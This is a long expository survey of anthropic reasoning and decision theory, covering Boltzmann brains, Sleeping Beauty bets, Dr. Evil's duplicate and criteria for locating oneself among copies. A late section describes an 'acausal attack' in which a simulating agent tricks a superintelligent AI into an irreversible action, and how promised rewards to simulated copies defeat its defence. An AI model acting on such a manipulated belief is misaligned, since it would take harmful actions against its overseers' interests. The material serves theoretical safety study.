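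The evidence comes from mainstream physics. Maggiani, in *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*, explains that the standard model of cosmology, taken at face value, describes a universe that expands forever and cools towards about 2 × 10^−30 kelvin. Because that temperature is above zero, random fluctuations never stop. (Some physicists doubt that these fluctuations would really produce brains.)

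The statistical step usually relies on a principle of indifference, which requires a person who knows that her world contains several observers whose experiences she could not tell from her own to give equal credence to being each of them. The principle does not apply across different worlds, so she need not take seriously the idea that only one deluded brain in a vat exists.

The conclusion alone would change few decisions, because inert copies make no difference when an agent compares policies. But to avoid the conclusion, an agent has to give up some other belief, and that can change what she ought to do.

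Carroll would reject the cosmology. If a woman concludes that she is a Boltzmann brain, she must also accept that her memories of learning physics formed by chance, and those memories were her only reason for the conclusion. Carroll calls theories with this defect *cognitively unstable* and proposes giving them a prior probability of zero or nearly zero.

Elga (2024), in *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains*, points out that this proposal would have strange practical consequences. Computer simulations might also contain huge numbers of badly misled minds, and people could control whether those simulations run. Suppose engineers build sensors that will start such simulations if a nuclear war breaks out. Someone who is certain that those minds will never exist must expect either that something will stop the engineers from building the system, however carefully they work, or that there will be no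 nuclear war. If she thinks the engineers can build it, she should regard it as an excellent way to prevent nuclear war.

Dogramaci accepts the cosmology but rejects the statistical inference, because such an inference fails when one knows something more specific about the case at hand. Most birds can fly, but that is no reason to think that a particular penguin can. The evidence that there will be many Boltzmann brains is part of a large body of science that also includes evidence that we have human bodies and live on an old planet. *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument* (2024) similarly argues that the standard argument relies on laws of physics but leaves out the records from which people inferred those laws.

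Dogramaci thinks one cannot always dismiss statistics in this way. Suppose 90% of the people in an experiment receive a drug that makes them hallucinate an apple. A participant who sees an apple should conclude that it is probably a hallucination. She can doubt the apple and still believe in the experiment, because her reasons for believing in the experiment do not depend on the apple being real. Belief in Boltzmann brains does depend on ordinary science, so she could not discard that science and keep the belief.

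By this reasoning, every Boltzmann brain with the same evidence should also conclude that it is an ordinary person. Dogramaci accepts this and says the brains would be rational but wrong. In *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024) add a Bayesian argument that evidence for vast numbers of duplicate brains does not confirm that one is a duplicate.

### A pill that scrambles labels

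Elga agrees that it would be unreasonable to become confident that one is a Boltzmann brain, but denies that one may therefore go on trusting ordinary science. To explain why, he imagines a woman who swallows a pill and then reads on the bottle that it is Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random text on pill bottles. She can trust the label only if she hasn't taken the drug, but according to the label she has.

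Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, shows that this apparent trap disappears once we specify what she believed beforehand. He considers three versions:

- She was certain that the bottle was accurately labelled and that only Labelscramble could make her misread it. She should now be certain that she took Labelscramble. Her reason is that she would not have seen those words otherwise, so she doesn't need to trust her reading.
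- She also allowed for other drugs, a mislabelled bottle and failing eyesight, all about equally good at explaining what she sees. She should conclude that something is wrong, without being confident of any one explanation.
- She knew that a mislabelled bottle always carries the name of a real drug, whereas Labelscramble produces 100 random characters. Since random characters are almost always gibberish, a readable label is strong evidence that she did *not* take Labelscramble.

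The version with random characters most closely resembles the Boltzmann brain case. Brains that form by chance can probably have a far wider range of experiences than humans do, so any particular orderly experience is much less likely for one of them. If the principle of indifference is right, a person with orderly experiences should usually conclude that she is human and that the universe is too small to contain Boltzmann brains, even though her cosmological evidence suggests that it is large. Elga credits this point partly to the physicist Don Page. Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, argues that ordinary Bayesian reasoning rules out theories dominated by Boltzmann brains, without Carroll's extra rule. If the principle of indifference is wrong, a person can believe that the universe is large and that she is an ordinary human in it. Elga does not decide between these positions,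 but neither is unstable.

Pittard argues in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge* that a person who concludes that her cosmological evidence is misleading still faces the real threat. Someone who seems to have learned that science supports a self-undermining theory has reason to think that she is wrong about what the evidence shows, even if she is sure that she isn't a Boltzmann brain.

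Pittard's worry matters more for action, because a human whom the science has misled can still act. Suppose an astronomer can spend $1 million on a telescope that will produce results worth $3 million if current cosmology is roughly right, and nothing otherwise. If she is a Boltzmann brain, no telescope gets built whatever she decides. If she is human, she should build it only if the chance that the cosmology is right is above one in three. Her credence that she is a Boltzmann brain does not affect this threshold, but she may have to decide against building if she suspects that the science has misled her. On Maggiani's view, she can probably go ahead. He suggests treating the standard model as reliable within a limited domain that excludes the immense timescales on which Boltzmann brains would come to outnumber us.

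### Betting when some of the bets are fake

The astronomer left the Boltzmann brains out of her calculation. A person who updates her beliefs and then bets on them can easily forget to leave out inert copies, as a version of the *Sleeping Beauty* problem shows. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. After heads, they wake her on Monday only. After tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. She can't tell these awakenings apart. Philosophers called *halfers* think her credence in tails should be 1/2 when she wakes. *Thirders* think it should be 2/3, because two of the three possible awakenings follow tails.

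Suppose that at each awakening Beauty may accept a bet that loses $15 if the coin landed heads and wins $10 if it landed tails. On Tuesday the bet is fake and no money changes hands whatever she says, so Beauty on Tuesday is an inert copy as far as money is concerned. If she is a thirder, she can calculate the value of accepting in at least two ways, and an updateless agent has another.

| Method | Calculation | Value of accepting |
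|---|---|---|
| Credence in tails, ignoring the fake bet | 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 15 | +$1.67 |
| Credence in each awakening, with the fake bet worth nothing | 1/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 0 − 1/3 × 15 | −$1.67 |
| Updateless sum over the two outcomes of the toss | 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 15 | −$2.50 |

Beauty should refuse the bet, because she would lose an average of $2.50 per experiment by accepting it. Her credence of 2/3 is not necessarily a mistake, but the top row counts both awakenings after tails as chances to win $10, when only one of them is. Once she corrects this, she refuses, as the updateless agent does. She calculates an average loss of $1.67 per awakening, and the agent calculates an average loss of $2.50 per experiment. There are 1.5 awakenings per experiment on average, so the agent's figure is always 1.5 times hers, and the two methods always agree about whether to accept.

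More fake bets make the error worse. If tails brought one real bet and 998 fake ones, a thirder would be 99.9% confident in tails when she woke, and the careless calculation would value the bet at almost $10. The correct calculation gives a loss of half a cent per awakening, and the updateless sum is still −$2.50. A person who bets that the universe is large could make the same mistake by counting Boltzmann brains that only seem to remember being offered the bet. Although these brains will never collect any winnings, counting them may raise her credence that she will win.

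Beauty can also go wrong by counting the same win twice. She might reason that if it is Tuesday, accepting now shows that she also accepted on Monday and won $10. Both awakenings after tails then seem to bring her $10, and the total goes back to +$1.67. If she treats her choices as linked in this way, she should give tails a probability of 1/2. This fits Armstrong's observation that a halfer who follows evidential decision theory generally makes the same choices as a thirder who follows causal decision theory.

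Bradley and Leitgeb (2006), in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, use a similar case to argue that the odds at which someone should bet can differ from her credence. In their example, a fair coin determines which bets a person gets. After tails, she gets two real bets on heads at even odds. After heads, she gets one real bet on heads and hallucinates another, in an order she doesn't know. Since she has two indistinguishable experiences either way, they argue that her credence in heads should stay at 1/2. Suppose the stake is $10. When she is offered a bet, there is a 1/2 chance that the coin landed tails and she will lose $10 by accepting. There is a 1/4 chance that it landed heads and the bet is real, so she will win $10, and a 1/4 chance that it landed heads and the bet is hallucinated, so she will win nothing. Accepting is therefore worth −$2.50 on average, and she should bet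 as if the chance of heads were 1/3.

Beauty's fake bet was on tails, but in both cases the bet that isn't real is one she would have won. Bradley and Leitgeb conclude that credences are a poor guide to betting whenever the size or existence of a bet depends on the outcome and the bettor can't tell.

Bradley and Leitgeb developed the case in reply to the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, who argued that Beauty must be a thirder to avoid a guaranteed loss. Suppose she accepts a £15 bet on tails at even odds on Sunday, and then a £10 bet on heads at even odds whenever she wakes. She ends up £5 worse off either way, since after heads she loses £15 and wins £10, and after tails she wins £15 and loses £10 twice. Bradley and Leitgeb agree that she should refuse the bets on heads, but they think this shows only how she should bet, not what she should believe. Rees, in *Why Betting Odds and Credences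 Come Apart*, suggests that betting odds, rather than credences, guide rational action in such cases.

### Doing without self-locating credences

If only the bets matter, an agent may not need a credence about which copy it is. Armstrong takes this view in his *anthropic decision theory*, a version of updateless and functional decision theory for agents with copies. The agent decides using the ordinary probability of the coin toss, its own values, and the fact that identical copies choose alike.

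In Armstrong's example, Beauty can buy a coupon at each awakening that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose her policy is to pay *x* pounds. If she wants the money for a cause, tails brings two profits of 1 − *x* and heads brings one loss of *x*, so the average gain is

1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x* = 1 − 3*x*/2.

She should buy at any price below 67p, as a thirder would. If she cares about the average gain of her copies instead, the two profits after tails count as one. The average gain is then 1/2 − *x*, and she should pay no more than 50p, as a halfer would. She can do either calculation without deciding which day it is. If Tuesday's coupon is fake, the Beauty with a cause makes only one profit after tails, so she too should pay no more than 50p.

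When agents aren't identical, Armstrong looks for beliefs about how their choices are related that come true if both agents hold them. Two similar agents who both believe they will choose alike often do. If they both believe they will choose differently, they may still reason the same way and choose alike, making the belief false. His theory doesn't settle how agents with different interests should divide the gains from cooperating, but it can handle some cases with infinitely many observers, where the usual rules for self-locating credence fail.

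But an agent that gives up these credences can no longer say what it will see next. Yudkowsky presents the difficulty in *Forcing Anthropics*. Someone looks at a digit of pi that you don't know. Depending on the digit, she creates either a billion copies of you in green rooms and one in a red room, or one in a green room and a billion in red rooms. You wake in a red room. Suppose you still think the two possibilities are equally likely, since somebody was going to wake in a red room either way. The same reasoning then applies to the very simple theory that every experience arises by chance somewhere. If that theory is true, somebody is certain to have the orderly experience you are having now, so your experience would be no evidence against it, although the theory predicts chaos in the next moment for almost everyone like you.

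Yudkowsky could not accept this, but he had no reply that avoided vague ideas such as the "amount" of a real process. A commenter answered that the number of copies belongs in the agent's utilities, not its probabilities. You may be unable to rule out being a Boltzmann brain, but you probably can't do much to help one anyway. This answer is enough for deciding whether to buy food for tomorrow, because the food is useful only if tomorrow is orderly, but it does not tell you whether to *expect* an orderly tomorrow.

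Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, treats that expectation as fundamental. He proposes that a person at any moment is a pattern, which includes her memories and current experiences, and that there is no further fact about which physical copy of the pattern she is. What happens to her next follows the probabilities that an ideal method of induction would derive from the pattern. A pattern full of memories of regular life on Earth will very probably be followed by more such experiences. Müller therefore says one should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are.

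An updateless agent will refuse the same bet if, like Adlam's bettor, it gives the brains' winnings no weight. Müller's advice depends on the much larger claim that the physical world is not fundamental. His published mathematical version also assumes that nobody ever forgets anything, which he regards as a flaw to fix. McQueen and Müller (2026) debate the proposal in *Realism about the external world*. McQueen defends an external physical world and objects to Müller's solution to the Boltzmann brain problem.

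### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Boltzmann brains usually vanish before their choices can affect them. Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, describes a copy that is just as powerless over the outside world but has much more to lose. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from his base on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never lies. The Force has created a duplicate of him, Dup, who is reading the same message in a replica of the base. It will treat Dup well if he surrenders and torture him if he doesn't.

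Elga argues that the reader of the message should be 50% confident that he is Dup, and should therefore surrender. His argument uses a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. Researchers toss it while a man, Al, is asleep, and they duplicate him whatever the result. When Al wakes, his credence in heads should be 10%, and learning that he is the original shouldn't change it. Suppose instead that the researchers let only the original wake after heads and only the duplicate wake after tails. Elga says that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, so his credence in heads should still be 10%. It follows that in the first case, given either result, Al should think it equally likely that he is the original or the duplicate.

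Someone who thinks that Al should trust his memories of being Al will reject the step in which only one man wakes, because they will take waking as a reason to believe that the coin landed heads. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects more generally that principles of indifference usually confuse risk with uncertainty. A man can be unsure which of the two he is without knowing that the chance is exactly one half.

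Even if the 50% is right, it doesn't determine what Dr. Evil should do. Suppose he values destroying the Earth at 60, being tortured at −100, and surrendering at 0. Dup has the same values and makes the same choice.

| What he cares about | How he reasons | Value of not surrendering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only destroying the Earth | One policy for both men | 60 | Attack |
| Destroying the Earth and the welfare of both men | One policy for both men | 60 − 100 = −40 | Surrender |
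| Destroying the Earth and his own welfare | 50% credence, counting only what his own act causes | 1/2 × 60 − 1/2 × 100 = −20 | Surrender |
| Destroying the Earth and his own welfare | 50% credence, treating the two choices as linked | 60 − 1/2 × 100 = 10 | Attack |

In the last row, the Earth's destruction counts in full because it happens whichever man he is. If he is Dup, his refusal to surrender means that Dr. Evil refuses too. An updateless agent can have the values in the top two rows without assigning any credence to who he is, so Weatherson's objection doesn't affect those results. As in the bomb case, the updateless approach cannot represent a man who wants to avoid torture only if *he* will suffer it.

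Elga is uneasy that, on his own view, the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could protect himself in advance by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as him and set to be tortured if it ever surrendered. He would then think he was probably one of those brains and refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains that would suffer if they *didn't* surrender, and Dr. Evil could respond with millions of his own.

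The race would have no effect on a Dr. Evil who cared only about destroying the Earth. If he cared about everyone's welfare, the number of brains should matter to him, because each extra one could suffer. But the Force makes duplicates only to influence him, so if it could predict that he would ignore its message, it would have no reason to create Dup.

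## Locating oneself by computation or by influence

Unlike Dr. Evil, who knew that the man in the replica base was his exact duplicate, an agent usually has to work out which processes count as copies of it, and its decision may depend entirely on the answer. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld shows this with two buttons. A woman in a room with a button knows that one of two possible worlds is real, and she starts by giving them even odds. Each world contains one person in a room like hers. Pressing the button creates 1 unit of utility in world 1 but destroys 50 units in world 2. The two people have similar minds and the same goals. She knows that the person in world 1 would be her.

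If the person in world 2 would be her too, pressing is worth ½ × 1 − ½ × 50, or −24.5, so she shouldn't press the button. If the person in world 2 would be somebody else, she can infer from her own existence that world 2 isn't real, so pressing is worth +1. She could know every physical detail of both worlds and still not know which calculation to use.

In a second version, both people live in the same world, and the answer also depends on her decision theory. Under CDT, she presses if she is sure that she is the person with the harmless button, because her press doesn't cause the other person's. If she thinks she is equally likely to be either person, pressing is again worth −24.5, so she refrains. Under EDT, she refrains in both cases if the two people nearly always choose alike, because her pressing would be a sign that the other person had pressed too, for a total of about −49.

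Oesterheld points out that this is essentially Newcomb's problem. According to *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, many defenders of FDT say that someone facing the two boxes can't tell whether she is the real person or the predictor's simulation. If she gives each a 50% chance and cares what the real person wins, then under CDT taking one box is worth $499,500 more than taking both (½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000). CDT recommends taking one box as long as her chance of being the simulation is above about 0.1%. But if the predictor worked from notes instead of a simulation, CDT would recommend taking both, even if the prediction were just as accurate.

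### Two criteria

*Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, describes agents as instantiations of a decision algorithm. This suggests a *computational-identity criterion*, under which a physical process counts as the agent if it runs the agent's algorithm. If the agent has already observed something, the process must also have received the same input.

Under the *action-coupling criterion*, a physical process counts as the agent only if its output has effects that the agent can use or cares about. For an agent that cares only about its owner's money, the two criteria compare as follows.

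| Process | Does it run the algorithm? | Does its output have effects the agent cares about? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot at a live button | Yes | Yes |
| Predictor's computer | Yes | Yes |
| Sealed simulation | Yes | No |
| Boltzmann brain | Yes | No |
| Arm that follows a recording of the robot's run | No | Yes |

The last row shows why coupling can be necessary but not sufficient. Many things other than the agent affect the owner's money, including the weather. Coupling alone also can't settle the two-button case, because both buttons work. The woman needs to know whether the button in world 2 depends on her algorithm.

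That dependence can be partial. Let *d* be how much likelier the person in world 2 is to press if the woman's algorithm returns *press* than if it returns *do not press*. An updateless agent, which keeps world 2 in its calculation, values pressing at

½ × 1 − ½ × 50 × *d* = 0.5 − 25*d*.

The agent should press only if *d* is below 2%. *d* is 0% if the person in world 2 is a stranger who decides by tossing a coin, and 100% if she is an exact copy. For a less exact copy, *d* might be 30%, and the agent can do the calculation without deciding whether such a copy is "really" the same agent.

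### The argument for coupling

The simplest argument for the action-coupling criterion has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A possible location matters to a choice only if the agent's output has effects there.
2. An agent needs bridge hypotheses only in order to choose.
3. Therefore, an agent can drop any bridge hypothesis that places it where its output has no effects.

The first premise follows from the algebra of inert copies, as long as "effects" includes what a copy later feels. "Location" must also be read broadly, because copies that no physical process ever runs can still matter.

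The second premise is harder to defend. A patient who is awake but completely paralysed may hear footsteps and expect the nurse to come in. She can't act on this expectation, but it may still be right or wrong, and to form it she needs some link between the physical hospital and what she hears. A commenter on a post by Bensinger makes the general point that anyone who believes in a physical layer needs a bridge hypothesis to connect it to her perceptions.

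Wrong expectations that the patient forms while she can't move may lead to bad decisions later. If she can move again next month, she will act on what she learned while lying still. A defender of coupling could answer that a wrong expectation does no harm while she can't act on it, but this is true only if she never recovers.

The machine with the cut cable could have the same problem. Suppose the program returns *press* and sees through its camera that the arm hasn't moved. If it has dropped the hypothesis that its output goes nowhere, it has to explain the failure another way, such as by a burnt-out motor. When the owner next asks for a report, the program requests a $400 motor when it needs only a $2 cable. An agent that uses the coupling criterion must therefore consider every later effect of its present thoughts, including effects through memory. It should also distinguish leaving a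 hypothesis out of one calculation, which is often harmless, from giving it a probability of zero, which prevents the agent from learning that the hypothesis is true.

Coupling also comes in degrees, so a criterion that uses it to decide whether a process counts as the agent needs a threshold. Suppose an agent ignores any copy with less than a 1% chance of affecting anything. There are 10,000 sealed simulations, and each has a 0.1% chance that its operator will look at the result and send the owner $200 if it is *do not press*. Together they make *do not press* worth $2,000 on average, but the agent ignores them all and presses to get $5. A lower threshold would lead to the same error if there were enough copies. The agent would do better to multiply each effect by its probability, as the updateless formula requires, but that makes the criterion unnecessary.

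The last difficulty is that someone has to decide what counts as a process's output. The computer running a sealed simulation produces voltages, heat and fan noise at some speed of the fan. If we take the voltage on a disconnected wire as the output, the computer is unlinked. But if the fan spins faster when the program returns *press*, we could take the fan speed as the output, and the fan would then be an actuator. The choice is easy for a robot built for a purpose, but a brain that forms by chance has no designer to say which of its parts carries the output. To apply the coupling criterion to such a brain, an agent must already have the kind of interpretation that the identity criterion requires.

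### How loosely a process can run an algorithm

Oesterheld suspects that there is no objective fact about whether a physical process runs a particular algorithm, since there seems to be no way to test it. MacAskill makes the same complaint with his two calculators, which run the same algorithm or different ones depending on what a minus sign means. In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent should therefore take one box on one reading of the symbols in the predictor's computer and two boxes on another. MacAskill expects the problem to remain if FDT requires only a *similar* algorithm, or if it relies on subjunctive dependence between different ones. He thinks the best reply would be a convincing theory of when two processes run the same algorithm. But most existing theories count one process as running very many algorithms at once, because its physical states can correspond to computational states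 in more than one way.

Notation alone shouldn't matter to the agent, just as a brain's reversed wiring didn't. She needs to know how the contents of box B would change with her output, regardless of what the symbols in the predictor's computer "really" mean.

MacAskill's case, in which an economy happens to share the structure of an agent's algorithm, is more serious because nobody has shown that Chalmers's requirement about other inputs leaves only one interpretation of a process.

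If Oesterheld is right, there may be no objectively correct decision theory. A commenter reasons that if there is no fact about whether an algorithm exists, there is no fact about whether an agent does. Oesterheld accepts that some relativism follows and suggests that decision theories may be like goals or prior probabilities, which people can't justify without assuming other goals or priors. The commenter answers that a starting point can be right or wrong about reality even if nobody can prove which.

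MacAskill also objects that FDT leads to arbitrary jumps. In his example, a lesion inclines people to take one box and also causes money to appear in box B. An FDT agent would treat the link between its choice and the money as a mere correlation and take both boxes. In a second version, the lesion has its effect through a person, who examines it, predicts what the agent will choose and puts the money in the box. Here the agent presumably takes one box. MacAskill then makes this person less and less sophisticated, until she barely understands what she is doing. At some point a tiny change must switch FDT's recommendation from one box to two.

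The objection is strong against a theory that counts the predictor fully if she is running the algorithm and not at all otherwise. It is weaker if dependence comes in degrees. Let *d* now be how much likelier box B is to be full if the agent's algorithm returns *one box* than if it returns *two boxes*. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 × *d* − $1,000 more than taking both. The recommendation changes when *d* is 0.1%, where the two options are worth the same, so a small change in *d* can reverse the recommendation but only slightly changes the difference in value between the options. Any theory that compares expected values has switching points like this. The reply assumes that *d* has a definite value, and FDT has no general method for finding it.

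### Same outputs, same agent

Oesterheld considers saying that a physical process runs a program to the extent that its results correlate with the program's output, which would avoid having to interpret what goes on inside the process. This idea is behaviourist because it relies only on what a system does. Johannes Treutlein shared a post in 2017 titled *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges*.

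Oesterheld's main objection uses two programs that sort lists. Insertion sort takes each item in turn and puts it in its place among those already sorted. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and combines them. Both return the same result for every list, so on the behaviourist proposal a machine running either program would count as running the other. But they go through very different steps, and Oesterheld remarks that their "subjective experiences" would differ too. If a mind's experiences depend on its steps, two minds could always act alike and still feel different.

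This is a good objection to the proposal as an account of experience, but not to using outputs to make decisions. If an owner needs two robots to return the same list, it doesn't matter that one uses insertion sort and the other uses merge sort.

However, the example shows again that what counts as an output is partly a matter of interpretation. To sort a million items in random order, insertion sort makes about 250 billion comparisons and merge sort about 20 million. Their outputs are identical if only the sorted list counts, but arguably not if the time taken to produce it counts too.

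Oesterheld also objects that a correlation doesn't translate into a single probability that a process is running the program. Suppose the program returns *press* half the time. One machine always presses when the program returns *press*, and presses half the time when it doesn't. Another presses 75% of the time when the program returns *press* and 25% of the time when it doesn't. Each machine matches the program in 75% of cases. If the first machine doesn't press, we can be certain that the program returned *do not press*, while the second machine never gives us certainty. We can't tell from either fact whether the machine is 75% likely to be running the program. The two machines are still equivalent for the choice of whether to press, because returning *press* makes each of them 50 percentage points more likely to press. Requiring a perfect correlation would completely exclude a process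 that made one mistake in a million runs.

### An agent that doesn't look for itself

Oesterheld thinks the behaviourist idea is on the right track, and he develops it into a version of EDT that doesn't need to locate the agent in the world. The agent imagines that every possible world contains an extra entity that runs her algorithm but has no physical effects, and she pretends to be certain that she is this entity. (Oesterheld borrows Fallenstein's word "l-zombie" for the entity, but he treats it as a useful fiction.) Because the entity is present in every world, her existence doesn't rule any of them out. She compares her options by asking how the entity's output correlates with what happens in each world.

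Inert copies need no special treatment here, because nothing the agent values correlates with their output. Worlds that contain many closely correlated agents have more influence on her choice. In the case with one button in each world, she doesn't press, because world 2 might be real and she treats the person there as choosing the way she does.

Wei Dai commented that UDT had worked like this from the beginning. Oesterheld agreed that UDT doesn't need phenomenological bridges, and said that his contribution was a different reason for wanting a theory that doesn't need them. A causal decision theorist can't use this method, because the imaginary entity causes nothing, so every option would look equally good if she pretended to be it. She can take a person's actions into account only if she believes that she might be that person.

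A drawback of this method is that an agent who never updates on her own existence keeps giving weight to worlds where she plainly doesn't exist. Oesterheld finds this counterintuitive and says that mapping yourself onto a fiction is, in a way, just a very wrong answer to the question of where you are. He wonders whether it would be more reasonable to keep ordinary EDT and treat anything that could be you as you.

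The bridges have probably not disappeared completely, either. A policy assigns an action to every input, so somebody must still specify which physical events are inputs. If an engineer gives the robot an infrared camera, its old policy has no entry for what it now receives. Agents that do use bridges may face a similar problem. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger worries that rules that suit one kind of brain may fail when that brain expands its visual cortex onto new hardware. An agent using UDT must still judge which events depend on its output.

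### Charging each location for its description

Solomonoff induction offers a different way to weigh possible locations, which depends neither on a yes-or-no test of identity nor on influence. *Does SI disfavor computationalism* (2025) divides the model that such a reasoner would use into three parts: a description of the physical world, a bridge from physical states to experiences, and a pointer to the reasoner's location. If these take *L*₁, *L*₂ and *L*₃ bits to write down, the hypothesis has a prior weight of

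2^−(*L*₁ + *L*₂ + *L*₃).

Suppose two cameras have recorded identical pictures so far, and a reasoner doesn't know which one supplies its data. *What does Solomonoff induction say about brain duplication* explains that the reasoner should give the two cameras roughly equal weight unless one is easier to specify. If a gigantic arrow points at one of them, the reasoner may be able to describe that camera more briefly. An arrow that shortens the description by 10 bits makes that camera 1,024 times as likely as the other, even if its cable is cut and the other camera controls a robot.

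Weighting locations by description length can provide the expectations that a purely practical approach leaves out. Picking out one of 2^100 Boltzmann brains takes about 100 bits, so each gets about 1/2^100 of the weight, and their number does not increase their total weight. Picking out a brain with orderly memories from the chaotic ones takes further bits, because the description of its location must include the information that makes its memories orderly. For a person on Earth, the laws of physics already supply much of that order, so the location needs fewer of these bits. A reasoner that weights locations this way can therefore expect an orderly tomorrow whether or not it can affect what happens.

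But description lengths depend on the language. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, points out that there are infinitely many universal Turing machines, the idealised computers that can run any program, and each gives its own set of weights. One might have a one-symbol name for the camera without the arrow. Dai doesn't know what could justify treating any one machine as the objective standard. He adds that computation is only a small part of mathematics, so the method leaves out possible worlds that no program describes.

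It may also be hard to combine with the computational-identity criterion. *Does SI disfavor computationalism* presents an argument, credited to the blogger cube_flipper, that bridges to computations are longer than bridges to simple physical phenomena. A bridge to the electromagnetic field in a brain has to pick out a pattern in that field. A bridge to a program on a computer also has to describe how electrical components make up logic gates, how gates run machine code, and how machine code runs the program. If five such layers add 10 bits each, the program gets about a quadrillionth of the weight it would have without them. Under the identity criterion, the number of layers makes no difference, since a program inside an emulator is still the same program.

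The post questions this conclusion because there may be a short general rule for when any physical structure runs a computation. But it acknowledges that nobody has found such a rule and that the right one might not be computable. A commenter suggests that a computational bridge could be simpler than a physical one if a person's mind kept moving to new kinds of hardware, because one rule would cover every kind, whereas a physical bridge would need a new clause for each.

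### A stranger who runs copies of you

Long bridge hypotheses can also leave an agent unsure which physical object it is. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel describe a superintelligent AI, Kappa, that treats itself as separate from the physical world and so needs bridge hypotheses for both its percepts and its actions. At first, Kappa considers itself about as likely to be a random clump of dust in outer space as a robot, because the bridges to each are about equally long.

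Suppose an agent, Mu, lives in a purely hypothetical universe with very simple laws. Mu wants to influence our universe but has no physical contact with it. It can still work out what Kappa would see here and run simulations in which copies of Kappa see the same things. Kappa can't tell whether it is in our universe or in one of Mu's simulations. If Mu presents the simulated data at a location that is easy to describe, Kappa may find the simulation hypothesis simpler than the truth. Mu then makes the simulation diverge from our universe at a chosen moment, so that Kappa expects some irreversible action to turn out well and takes it in our universe.

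In *Summary of the acausal attack issue for AIXI* (2021), Appel explains when this would work. AIXI is an idealised agent that combines Solomonoff induction with a rule for maximising reward. The true hypothesis describes our universe and the bridge to the victim's observations. The rival describes the attacker's universe and the channel through which the attacker supplies data. Suppose the true hypothesis takes 500 bits for the universe and 300 for the bridge, while the rival takes 550 bits for the universe and 50 for the channel. The rival is 200 bits shorter, so it starts with 2^200 times the weight. If the rival were instead 20 bits longer, the true hypothesis would start with about a million times the weight.

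A universe containing both Mu and a simulation of our world could be simpler to describe than our world alone, because Solomonoff induction penalizes a program's length and not its running time. A few simple laws can produce a vast history in which Mu evolves and works out the bridge to Kappa's camera. The program then computes the 300 bits for that bridge, so they don't add to its length.

A commenter doubts that most agents would be attacked from a simple universe, because there are few simple universes and a great many complicated ones. Appel replies that a universe where someone runs a powerful Solomonoff-style agent is an unusually attractive target.

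*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) lists other obstacles to the attack. Mu's universe must produce intelligent life fairly early, since a very late date takes more bits to specify. Its inhabitants must have a lot of computing power, care about other universes, and perhaps coordinate with rival attackers. Kappa's own universe must be simple enough to simulate, and Kappa must be able to reason about Mu. Every important moment that passes without interference counts against the hypothesis. The post concludes that the argument isn't obviously flawed but that the attack probably wouldn't succeed in practice.

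Kappa seems able to defend itself by using the action-coupling criterion. Suppose Mu wants Kappa to hand over a factory. Kappa would lose 100 units by doing so in the real world, but it is 99.9% confident that it is in a simulation. If Mu ends every simulation as soon as Kappa has chosen, the simulated copies are inert. Handing over the factory then has an expected value of 0.999 × 0 − 0.001 × 100, or −0.1, so Kappa refuses.

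But Mu can promise every obedient copy a reward worth 10 units. Handing over the factory is then worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.1, or 9.89, so Kappa should do it. The simulated copies now satisfy the coupling criterion, because their output determines whether they receive something Kappa wants. A reward of just over 0.1 would have been enough. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* observes that this works even on a causal decision theorist, who doesn't try to influence other universes but wants the reward if she is probably in the simulation. The post's author replies that Kappa will learn something if the reward never arrives, but the commenter answers that by then it may be too late, since Kappa can't take the factory back.

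Another commenter suggests that Kappa should refuse on principle, because simulators will bother with Kappa only if it responds to them. Similar reasoning would have protected Dr. Evil. A critic objects that Kappa's prior would lead it to believe that handing over the factory was likely to have good results, so it wouldn't experience the attack as an offer it could turn down.

Mu's reward gives no incentive to an agent that doesn't care about anything Mu controls. If Kappa wanted only to protect forests in our universe, Mu couldn't tempt it with trees in Mu's universe, whether simulated or real. But Kappa has to specify which universe is "ours". If it means the universe that contains Kappa, then under the identity criterion Mu's universe qualifies too. Kappa could try to identify our universe by its laws of physics instead, but Wei Dai imagines an attacker whose universe has the same laws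 as the target's and differs only in its starting conditions.

Kosoy and Appel respond by building a theory with no bridge rules. They say that such attacks would still be possible, but that the hostile hypotheses would no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one.

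## A formal theory of which computations the world runs

Kosoy and Appel begin with a description of the physical world that gives the agent no special place in it. The agent knows its own program and works out from the description whether the world runs that program and on which inputs, so it needs no separate bridge hypothesis. This method requires a definition of what it means for a world to run a program, and theirs is the most developed so far. They published the theory in 2021 as *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, and Kosoy has since renamed it *formal computational realism*. Daniel Filan's podcast interview *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* covers much of it without equations.

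### Beliefs as sets of probabilities

An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each possibility a single probability. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a set of probability distributions and treat them all as possible, without considering any of them more likely than another. Economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*. For example, someone might believe only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%. She works out the expected loss of each option at the least favourable probability and picks the option with the smallest result. If getting wet is a loss of 10 and carrying an umbrella is a loss of 2, going without has a worst expected loss of 6, at a 60% chance of rain, so she takes the umbrella.

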